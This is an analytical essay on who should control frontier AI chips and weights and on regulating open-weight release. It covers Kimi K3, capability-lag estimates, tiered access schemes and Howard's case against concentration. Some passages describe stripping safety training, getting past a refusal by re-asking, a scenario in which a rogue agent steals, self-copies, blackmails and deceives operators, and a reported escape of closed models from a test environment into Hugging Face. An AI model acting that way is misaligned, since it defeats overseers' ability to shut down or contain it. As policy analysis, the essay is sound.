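# Who should control frontier AI compute and models, and what the answer means for regulating open-weight release

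## What is being controlled, and who holds it now

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability of its time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running a training process on specialised computing hardware. Using the model takes more of the same hardware. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they own or rent and sell access through an app or a programming interface (an API). Others, including several Chinese companies, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Through 2026 governments have been arguing over whether to restrict publication of the most capable open-weight models.

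The argument about regulating open-weight release is also about who should hold and operate the hardware and the models. A rule against publishing weights leaves the capability with the developer that trained the model, the companies that run it, and the customers they choose to serve. Anyone considering such a rule has to ask whether those are the right holders and what they can do with that capability.

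### The layers, from chips to users

Frontier models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia designs most of them, AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones. A seller can refuse a sale, and a government can forbid one through export controls, but neither sees much of what a chip does after delivery. A user also doesn't have to own a chip to use it. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had reached export-restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called his comments unfounded, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, an overview for legal and security professionals.

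Chips sit in data centres. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI own many of the largest, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from companies like these. An operator knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long, and can cut them off. It does not ordinarily inspect what they are computing, so it is poorly placed to judge any single request.

The developer controls training. It chooses the data, decides what the model should decline to do, and can stop. Large amounts of compute help a developer train a model, but they keep competitors from matching it less than one might expect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's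 general capability index, against GPT-5's 150, with roughly one-eleventh of the training compute. Epoch marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, so the ratio is rough.

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run or alter the model. Controlling stored weights therefore means controlling who can copy them. A closed developer keeps its copies on its own servers and those of its cloud contractors. A thief who obtained one could do much the same things with it as someone who downloads an open model.

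Whoever hosts a model, meaning runs it for users, holds most of the day-to-day power over it. The host sees each request and answer, and can log, filter or decline them, replace the model with a corrected version overnight, or switch it off. The notes to Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* record such controls in use. Moonshot ran an in-house benchmark of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, on its own model and its American rivals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and hit a "fallback", which downgrades the request, on 13 others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 under its cyber safeguards.

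The outermost layer is the user's account. The service's operator decides who may open one and can ask for proof of identity, ban users, and reserve some capabilities for vetted customers.

A closed developer such as Anthropic controls training, weights, hosting and user access for its own models, but depends on other companies for chips and the buildings that house them. Google, which designs its own accelerators, comes closest to controlling all six layers.

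### What a developer gives up by publishing

Openness comes in degrees. A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, show it to a few vetted testers, sell access through an API, or let approved parties download it. It can also publish the weights, under a licence that is permissive or that restricts some uses. The most open releases also include the training data and code, so that outsiders could in principle rebuild the model. Most frontier releases include only the weights, although people often call any downloadable model "open source".

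A release can also move along this range. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more users access, including through the API, and published the weights after it had finished its safety evaluations.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes the same point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Release weakens or removes each of the host's powers. The developer cannot monitor a copy running on somebody else's machine. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights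 can usually undo this with a little more training. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, just by asking again. The developer can issue a corrected version, but this helps only those who install it. It can also take down the download page, but this does not remove existing copies.

These findings are more persuasive coming from Tse and colleagues than from a security agency, which one might expect to report them. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, whose own business includes publishing model weights.

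Developers keep some influence over a model after releasing its weights, because choices they made before release stay in it. The framework rates one of these choices, filtering hazardous material out of the training data, among the most durable defences available, although a user can still give the model the missing information later. The developer also keeps full control of its own hosted version. Much of the control it loses over other users passes to other hosts, since a person who uses an open model through a cloud company's API is subject to that company's logs and filters, if any. Control over closed models is also incomplete. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, and customers have been able to override its safeguards that way.

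### Whom "trusted" refers to

Many proposals would restrict access to the most capable systems to "trusted actors", meaning parties that some authority has vetted. The phrase can refer to quite different people.

A trusted party can be a developer that an authority permits to train a frontier model or hold its weights. The United States currently has no such permission to grant. ComplexDiscovery notes that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI development or release. A trusted party can also be an operator, meaning a company fit to run the compute and keep the weights on it safe, or a user, such as the security firms that Z.ai gave early access to GLM-5.3.

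Vetting developers, users or data-centre operators does not replace vetting the others. A developer with excellent security can sell to a customer who means harm, and a well-guarded data centre can host a model that nobody has tested. Publishing a model's weights also affects each kind of vetting differently. An authority can vet the developer until the day of release. Vetting users stops working after that day, because anyone can download the model and because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for people with no skill. Vetting operators remains partly effective as long as the model is too big to run outside a data centre.

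### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones, though the size of the gap depends on who measures it and on what. The usual method is to take a strong open model, find the closed model it roughly equals, and count the months between their releases. The main public estimates come from Epoch AI, AISI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running index of its research, has the newest figure.

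| Estimate | Open model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January 2026 | General capability, many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
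| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability index | 6–7 months |

Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, in November 2025. But the uncertainty range for K2.6, 148 to 159, also includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, so the average deserves more confidence than any single comparison.

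AISI looked only at hacking. Its short tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation, with five attempts at each. Its longer exercises require a model to carry out an attack from start to finish. One simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these exercises as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and they include no active defenders.

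AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. It is hard to tell whether it has since widened. Epoch's October figure is larger than AISI's result on short tasks, but it comes from a different test and a newer model. AISI had warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

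Four months is probably the low end of the gap in general capability. CAISI's larger figure rests partly on benchmarks that developers cannot have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests could overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, some of which may serve degraded versions.

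### Kimi K3

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the dispute urgent. Moonshot put the model online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. US officials accuse the company of training it on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, which Moonshot denies.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, in which each small piece of text passes through only 16 of the network's 896 sub-networks, or experts, so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces calculation but does not save much memory, because the machine has to keep all the experts ready.

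Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that it scored 57.1 on the broader Artificial Analysis index, fourth in the world. That was about three points behind the best closed model. The Axios headline overstated the evidence, since Moonshot AI's own launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". How K3 compares on cyber capability is less certain. In a preliminary comparison of American and Chinese models, CAISI estimated this from a single benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

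The licence, printed in full on Moonshot AI's download page *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for free, with two main conditions. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the first threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The legal control Moonshot has kept over hosting is therefore commercial, and the licence's only rule on misuse is that users must obey the law.

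Running the model also requires a lot of hardware. The programmer Simon Willison puts the weights at 1.56 terabytes (*moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about fifty of them just to hold the file. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. That recommendation is about efficiency, and Dell lists one of its Nvidia-based servers as compatible, so a smaller installation seems possible, but it would still be data-centre equipment. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run the model themselves because of the cost.

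They will rent it instead. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. The free weights had increased the number of hosts, but anyone without a data centre still had to use a host. That dependence may not last long for any given level of capability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

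## The case for confining the most capable systems to vetted actors

People who want to keep the strongest models off the open internet begin their argument with what a few users could do with them.

1. Some AI capabilities, above all in designing pathogens and attacking critical infrastructure, could let a small group do harm on a scale that used to take a state.
2. Any large population of users includes some who are malicious or careless, and a handful is enough.
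3. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor what people do with them.
4. So above some level of capability, only vetted parties should hold the weights or use the model without restrictions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest national-security version of this case. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a supplier to AI developers and the US military. They add the condition that the technology must favour attackers over defenders. They think technology that favours defenders should spread widely, even if some people misuse it.

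They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. They say the same of power and water systems, whose operators often can't shut them down to install security fixes and so leave known holes open for years. But they concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. The case for restricting a model that is good at hacking is therefore less clear than the case for restricting one that is good at virology. Accordingly, they suggest a narrow international red line for open weights, which would prohibit releasing models equal to an expert virologist.

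The number of people with access matters because small chances add up. Suppose each person with an unrestricted model has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance that at least one person does so is about 0.1% with a thousand such people and 63% with a million. These figures are invented, and real users differ greatly in intent and skill, but the example shows why advocates of restriction worry more about the worst user than the average one. Vetting is meant to reduce both the number of people with access and the chance that any one of them does harm.

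### A model that nobody can switch off

Similar reasoning applies to a model that acts on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person could cause people to lose control of AI by running a capable agent without safeguards. Somebody tried something like this with ChaosGPT, an agent told to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stronger agent to borrow the methods of North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It could pay for computing power with stolen money, copy itself to scattered data centres, and blackmail people who got in its way. Their scenario ends with hijacked robots spreading bioweapons, a much more speculative step than the theft and copying.

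If a closed model begins to behave this way, its operator can stop it by shutting it down, provided no copy has left the operator's servers. If the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, instruct the model to survive and spread, and restart it after someone else has shut it down.

A runaway model would still need hardware, which for Kimi K3 means data-centre equipment. Data-centre operators can cut off a customer, so the model would have to deceive them as well as pay them. This protection weakens as smaller models, which need less equipment, become as capable. Closed models would also probably reach the dangerous level first, which would give some months of warning and leave defenders with stronger systems than the runaway one. This lead helps only if the developer reports the danger and others act on it before someone publishes an equivalent model. Publication therefore doesn't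 make a catastrophe likely on its own, but it removes the simplest remedy, which is for the developer to shut the model down.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Advocates of restriction often compare frontier AI to nuclear technology. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Peter Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a licence and suggested the same for AI systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a great analogy", according to a rush transcript of the session (Hendrix, 2023).

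The nuclear comparison works best for chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat like enriched uranium. Few companies can make advanced chips, and inspectors can physically count the chips. Under the proposed scheme, a seller would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the declared chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and disable itself if it had been moved to a country where it wasn't allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can cooperate on this, as the United States and Russia did after the Soviet collapse, when the United States helped secure nuclear material that neither country wanted terrorists to have.

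The comparison with uranium is much weaker for model weights. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, and a thief who wants two bombs needs twice as much. Someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies for the price of the storage. A weapon design is a closer parallel, and Hendrycks and colleagues liken released weights to a published bioweapon "cookbook". But weights are easier to use than a bomb design, because someone with the design still has to find uranium. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and someone could ask a few questions about a pathogen with only a little time on rented chips.

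The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, as the comparison of Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 showed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. That correlation is a good reason to watch chips, but it doesn't stop the compute needed for a dangerous capability from falling. Refusing people access to AI also deprives them of more than refusing them enriched uranium, because hardly anyone has an everyday use for uranium.

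The comparison therefore supports tracking chips and guarding weights before release, but it offers no way to control weights afterwards. It also doesn't settle whether AI developers should need licences. Hendrycks and colleagues reject reactor-style licensing for them because the best safeguards change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to identify them. They prefer to combine mandatory government testing with a presumption that a developer is partly liable if someone uses its system to cause mass harm.

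### From one threshold to three tiers

Earlier in the same hearing, Altman had called for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away, as Hendrix records. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of compute used in training, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He wanted open-source developers, researchers and startups below the threshold to carry on largely as before. He had in mind future systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

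He never said outright that nobody should publish weights above the line. Pablo Chavez, a former policy executive at Google, took him to be suggesting it in *The AI Challenge* (2023), an article for Jordan Schneider's newsletter ChinaTalk. That reading is fair, since withdrawing a licence doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Chavez also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought it made no sense to open-source anything as powerful as AGI.

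The threshold suited a company that sold access to closed models, and openness below the threshold could suit it too. In October 2022 Altman had emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. One attraction was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which came out in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman.

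By 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. At the end of January he told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). In May he returned to the Senate and, according to Fortune (2025), warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes this as a notable shift towards a hands-off approach.

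That August OpenAI published an open-weight model in two sizes, its first since GPT-2. The company's statement, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), presented the release as a way to keep AI from being concentrated in the hands of a few. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology closed. According to a secondhand summary by Frontier Voices, Altman said in February 2026 that the company "should do more" on open source, while its flagship models remained closed. This split between open and closed models is roughly the one Altman described in 2023, except that OpenAI itself decides where to draw the line.

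A single threshold is crude because it treats a classroom toy the same as a model just short of dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) instead divides systems into three tiers that determine who may obtain a given capability. Regulators or national AI safety institutes would administer the tiers, which differ as follows.

| | Tier 1: Learning | Tier 2: Exploration | Tier 3: Frontier |
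|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Students, teachers, the public | Researchers, developers, businesses | Vetted organisations with a legitimate need |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below the frontier | At or near the frontier |
| Access | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises | Hosted, or under a structured agreement, with full logging |
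| Weights | Open | Open or gated, depending on the model | Not publicly downloadable |

An independent evaluator would score a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The system would then be placed in the highest tier that any of these scores indicates. A product sold for teaching would be placed in Tier 3 if tests showed it could help make a weapon. Autonomy runs from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, to level 4, where it can acquire resources or create further agents. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

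Toh and Jain also state the rule mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The widest access a system may have is

B = max { X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max }

Here R is the expected harm and R_max is the most a regulator will tolerate. R depends on capability C, autonomy A, the stakes of the domain D, and K, the control that remains through identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. K falls as access widens and rises with demonstrated safety S. As a system grows more capable, R rises, and narrowing access is the way to bring it back under R_max. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but Toh and Jain give no values for R or R_max, so a regulator can't use it to decide which models belong in Tier 3.

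They exclude open weights from Tier 3 partly because the host can no longer monitor, update or revoke a model once its weights are released. They also argue that a safety evaluation doesn't cover the untested versions people can make by altering the model afterwards. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. If someone tries to remove a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API, the provider can detect the attack and cut off the account.

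The scheme's own terms create two problems. First, its table of tiers defines Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier", which moves every few months, while its detailed criteria rely mainly on tests for dangerous capabilities. If regulators follow the table, last year's dangerous model eventually qualifies for open release just because better ones exist. If they follow the criteria, Tier 3 grows every year until it includes systems that run on a desktop computer. Second, an evaluator can't determine how autonomous a Tier 2 model will be once its weights are public because, as Toh and Jain say, anyone can wrap an open model in an agent with tools.

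Toh and Jain admit that their framework puts capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that it would make frontier releases rarer and more costly. Kimi K3, for example, would very probably belong in Tier 3, and its weights are already public.

### Who would hold the systems

Vetting the users of a frontier system does not settle who should build and run it. The main candidates are licensed private firms, a project run by one state, and a facility that several states share. They differ in how many insiders could misuse the system.

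Licensing private firms would change the least. Each firm has its own weights, engineers and cloud contractors, so every additional licence adds insiders. Altman told Senator Cory Booker in 2023 that having fewer companies to watch at the leading edge had benefits, although he also wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about spies, and about employees who might leak weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. They would give access to weights only to staff who need it, and would change the law so that firms can vet recruits more thoroughly. But they estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and think that excluding them would drive talent abroad. They therefore aim for security that stops terrorists and ideological leakers, and regard stopping a superpower as implausible.

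A state-run project could put the work on one site and require security clearances. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI. If such a project replaced the private developers, there would be far fewer insiders, but whoever ran it would control the country's only frontier system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses this risk by proposing specialised internal auditors, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and response plans for both weight theft and an internal power grab. These are sensible precautions, though a project's leaders can replace internal auditors more easily than external ones.

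Hendrycks and colleagues reject a Manhattan Project for AI mainly because of how other countries would react. Satellites could see the site, and rivals who expected the project to bring lasting American dominance would try to sabotage it. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists while several major powers hold it and deter one another, so their non-proliferation argument doesn't support restricting it to a single holder.

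A shared facility is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Chatham House explains that CERN's 23 member states fund it and that it mainly provides machines too expensive for most institutions to build. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed an AI version in 2017. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, notes that the idea remains ambiguous and could mean training frontier models, building socially useful applications or doing basic research.

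The Future of Life Institute summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University to centralise frontier training in one facility and share the resulting models under an international agency's supervision. Only countries that agreed to verifiable rules on safe computing could import chips in large numbers. A model could be stolen from fewer places during training, but each country that received a finished model would add its own staff to the people who could misuse it.

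Other plans would add a developer to the existing ones. The think tank ICFG wants a European facility with €35 billion over three years. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers" to produce frontier models, partly to protect its members' sovereignty. Adding producers would also increase the number of insiders. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches another design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he labels work in progress. It draws on Intelsat, the international consortium that built an early global satellite network. The project would therefore treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project, as a Forethought podcast puts it.

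No multinational facility is training frontier models yet. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, attributes the lack of support for one to the absence of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that building international institutions for AI may take years or decades. Open models trail closed ones by months, so such a facility could not govern the next few releases even if governments agreed on one tomorrow.

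### Sharing among the vetted

Under a 2023 proposal called "regulated source", a regulating body would publish standards for particular uses of AI and for the organisations that want to pursue them. Organisations that met the standards could be required to share their code and other technical assets, presumably including weights, with one another, and nobody else would get access. This is meant to weaken the race between developers, since a company gains less by rushing ahead if its qualified competitors will soon have the results. The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as its closest precedent, but the agency inspects nuclear facilities and has no comparable power to make companies share technology.

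Critics objected that this would concentrate power even more than closed development does. Today anyone can write a closed system and decide who gets it, but under regulated source they would need permission, which one critic considered nationalisation in all but name. Defenders of the proposal reply that closed development keeps each advance inside one company, while regulated source would share it with every organisation that had shown it was competent, so capability would be spread more widely among responsible holders than it is now. This depends on enough organisations being able to qualify. The defenders accept that standards tailored to a few large companies would be a problem, so they want the regulator to help new entrants qualify, to include academics and civil society as well as officials, and to be answerable in international courts.

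The reply works fairly well against the charge of concentration, but it makes the insider problem worse, because each organisation the regulator admits receives a copy of the model and has its own staff who could leak it. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. The proposal's defence is that people generally manage to keep important cryptographic keys secret, but the owner of a key doesn't have to give it to a competitor's engineers. Sharing also gives a company less reason to pay for training, since its rivals get the result. The proposal is meant to reduce the profit motive, but somebody still has to pay for the chips.

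## The case for spreading control through open weights

Defenders of open weights worry more about one party having sole control of a powerful model than about what its worst user might do. Even if an authority chooses a trustworthy holder today, that holder may not be trustworthy in ten years, because companies change owners and governments change leaders. Control over a decisive technology also attracts people who want power. On this view, safety depends on many parties having the models, because the only lasting protection is rivals who can resist a holder that abuses its position and offer its customers an alternative.

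In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) writes that good intentions "are not a governance system", and that democracy and open science both rest on scepticism about concentrated power. Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He thinks AI is drifting towards concentration because of the incentives of a few organisations and individuals, though he doesn't accuse anyone of planning a monopoly.

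### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He was responding to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by issuing licences.

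1. A capable AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that people will never use such a tool to do harm.
2. A developer that must guarantee safety therefore has to stop people from using the model directly. It can offer them only a restricted service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.
3. Insiders still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it without filters, so they can do far more with it than any customer can.
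4. A safety rule for models thus becomes a rule about who gets full access.
5. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, people with full access gain power over everyone else. They can use each model to build the next one faster, and they can shape what the public reads and believes.
6. Such power attracts people who crave it. They will pay to train their own models, steal the weights, or work their way to the top of the companies and agencies that control access.
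7. The rule ends up keeping the technology from the public without keeping it from the ruthless.

Howard tests the white paper's proposal against two possible futures. If progress stalls, the rules are unnecessary and at worst favour established companies a little. If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, they create the imbalance he fears. He would rather regulate what people do with models. Whoever causes harm would be liable for it, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would secure equipment that a dangerous plan needs, such as DNA printers.

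Howard's account of how safety rules turn into access rules is strong, because the holder of a model's weights does have the powers he lists. It is also hard for his opponents to dismiss, because if they believe a model could help one person kill millions, they have to accept that the company holding it is dangerous too. Whoever issues the licences would be, in his words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and therefore a target for capture.

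An opponent could accept all that and still deny that openness is the remedy. Howard reasons that most people are not "Bad Guys", so if everyone has powerful AI, defenders will far outnumber attackers. Outnumbering attackers helps when defending is about as easy as attacking, but much less where attackers have the advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues think they do in biology. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open weights for now, but expresses doubt that they will be sustainable in the long run.

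A regulator could also object to the word "guarantee". Governments license aircraft and medicines without requiring that they never kill anyone. A rule could set a tolerable level of risk, as Toh and Jain's formula does, and allow open release of every model below it. Howard's conclusion would then apply only to models above that level. The objection narrows his argument but doesn't defeat it, because those models matter most for the balance of power.

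Two of Howard's supporting claims have aged badly. He thought that determined outsiders could always pay to train their own model, since GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train and even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford that. Konwinski now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. This worsens the concentration Howard feared, but it also weakens his claim that controls on training are futile, because fewer people can afford to evade them by training a model of their own. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They may be wrong about how fast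 AI is moving, but many of them see the work at first hand.

### The letter of July 2026

Much of the American technology industry made a milder version of the case that same month, while the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. According to Willison, Microsoft shepherded the letter, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X.

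The signatories present open weights as the successor to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that when many organisations can adapt and sell advanced models, developers have to compete, and so do suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. A customer that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and doesn't get locked into one provider. The signatories also argue that outsiders cannot see when a closed model has failed, that relying on a few such models creates "single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response.

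They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow rules against unlawful copying of closed models instead of a broad crackdown.

The letter doesn't specify what evidence would make a restriction timely, so a company that expects to want a restriction next year could still sign in good conscience. That probably helped the list of signatories grow. It had more than 270 names by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google added their names over the first weekend. They did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched three days after the letter and whose members contribute security tools and code. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain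 industry support, but security commitments diverge*, takes this as a sign that supporting the letter requires less than joining the alliance. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban.

Most of the signatories would make money from a world with more open models.

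| Group | Examples | What open models offer them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More buyers of hardware |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Customers who rent machines to run the models |
| Open-model developers | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Freedom to keep publishing |
| Companies that build on models | Palantir, Perplexity, Replit | Lower prices and a choice of suppliers |
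| Closed-model developers | Google, OpenAI | Less obvious, though both also publish some open models |

Nvidia also benefits if model-making is spread among companies too weak to develop their own chips, as Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to develop theirs, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight*. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, had announced weeks earlier that it would build custom open-weight models for US agencies with Nvidia, AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports. On the other side, the closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown on Chinese rivals, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026). Financial interests therefore predict fairly well who signed first, but they don't help to decide whether those signatories were right.

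The claim about security has some recent support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's closed models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The incident shows that a closed model can do harm outside its developer's control, but it doesn't show that the same model would have been safer with its weights published.

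The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the signatories suggest. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that a programmer with a program's source code can rebuild it and take it in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its operating systems from open-source code. Someone who has only a model's weights can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from scratch, because the developer usually keeps the training data private. The paper argues that no outsider could have turned Meta's Llama 2 into Llama 3. Outsiders who find a flaw often cannot trace its cause either.

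This limits the control that customers gain. They can keep the version they downloaded for as long as they like, but they depend on the developer for a better one. Meta, one of the letter's original signatories, had already delayed its largest open model in 2025 and suggested that it might keep its most advanced future systems closed. Customers can still switch to another developer's open model, so their independence depends on several developers continuing to publish.

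### Rules that closed developers can meet more easily

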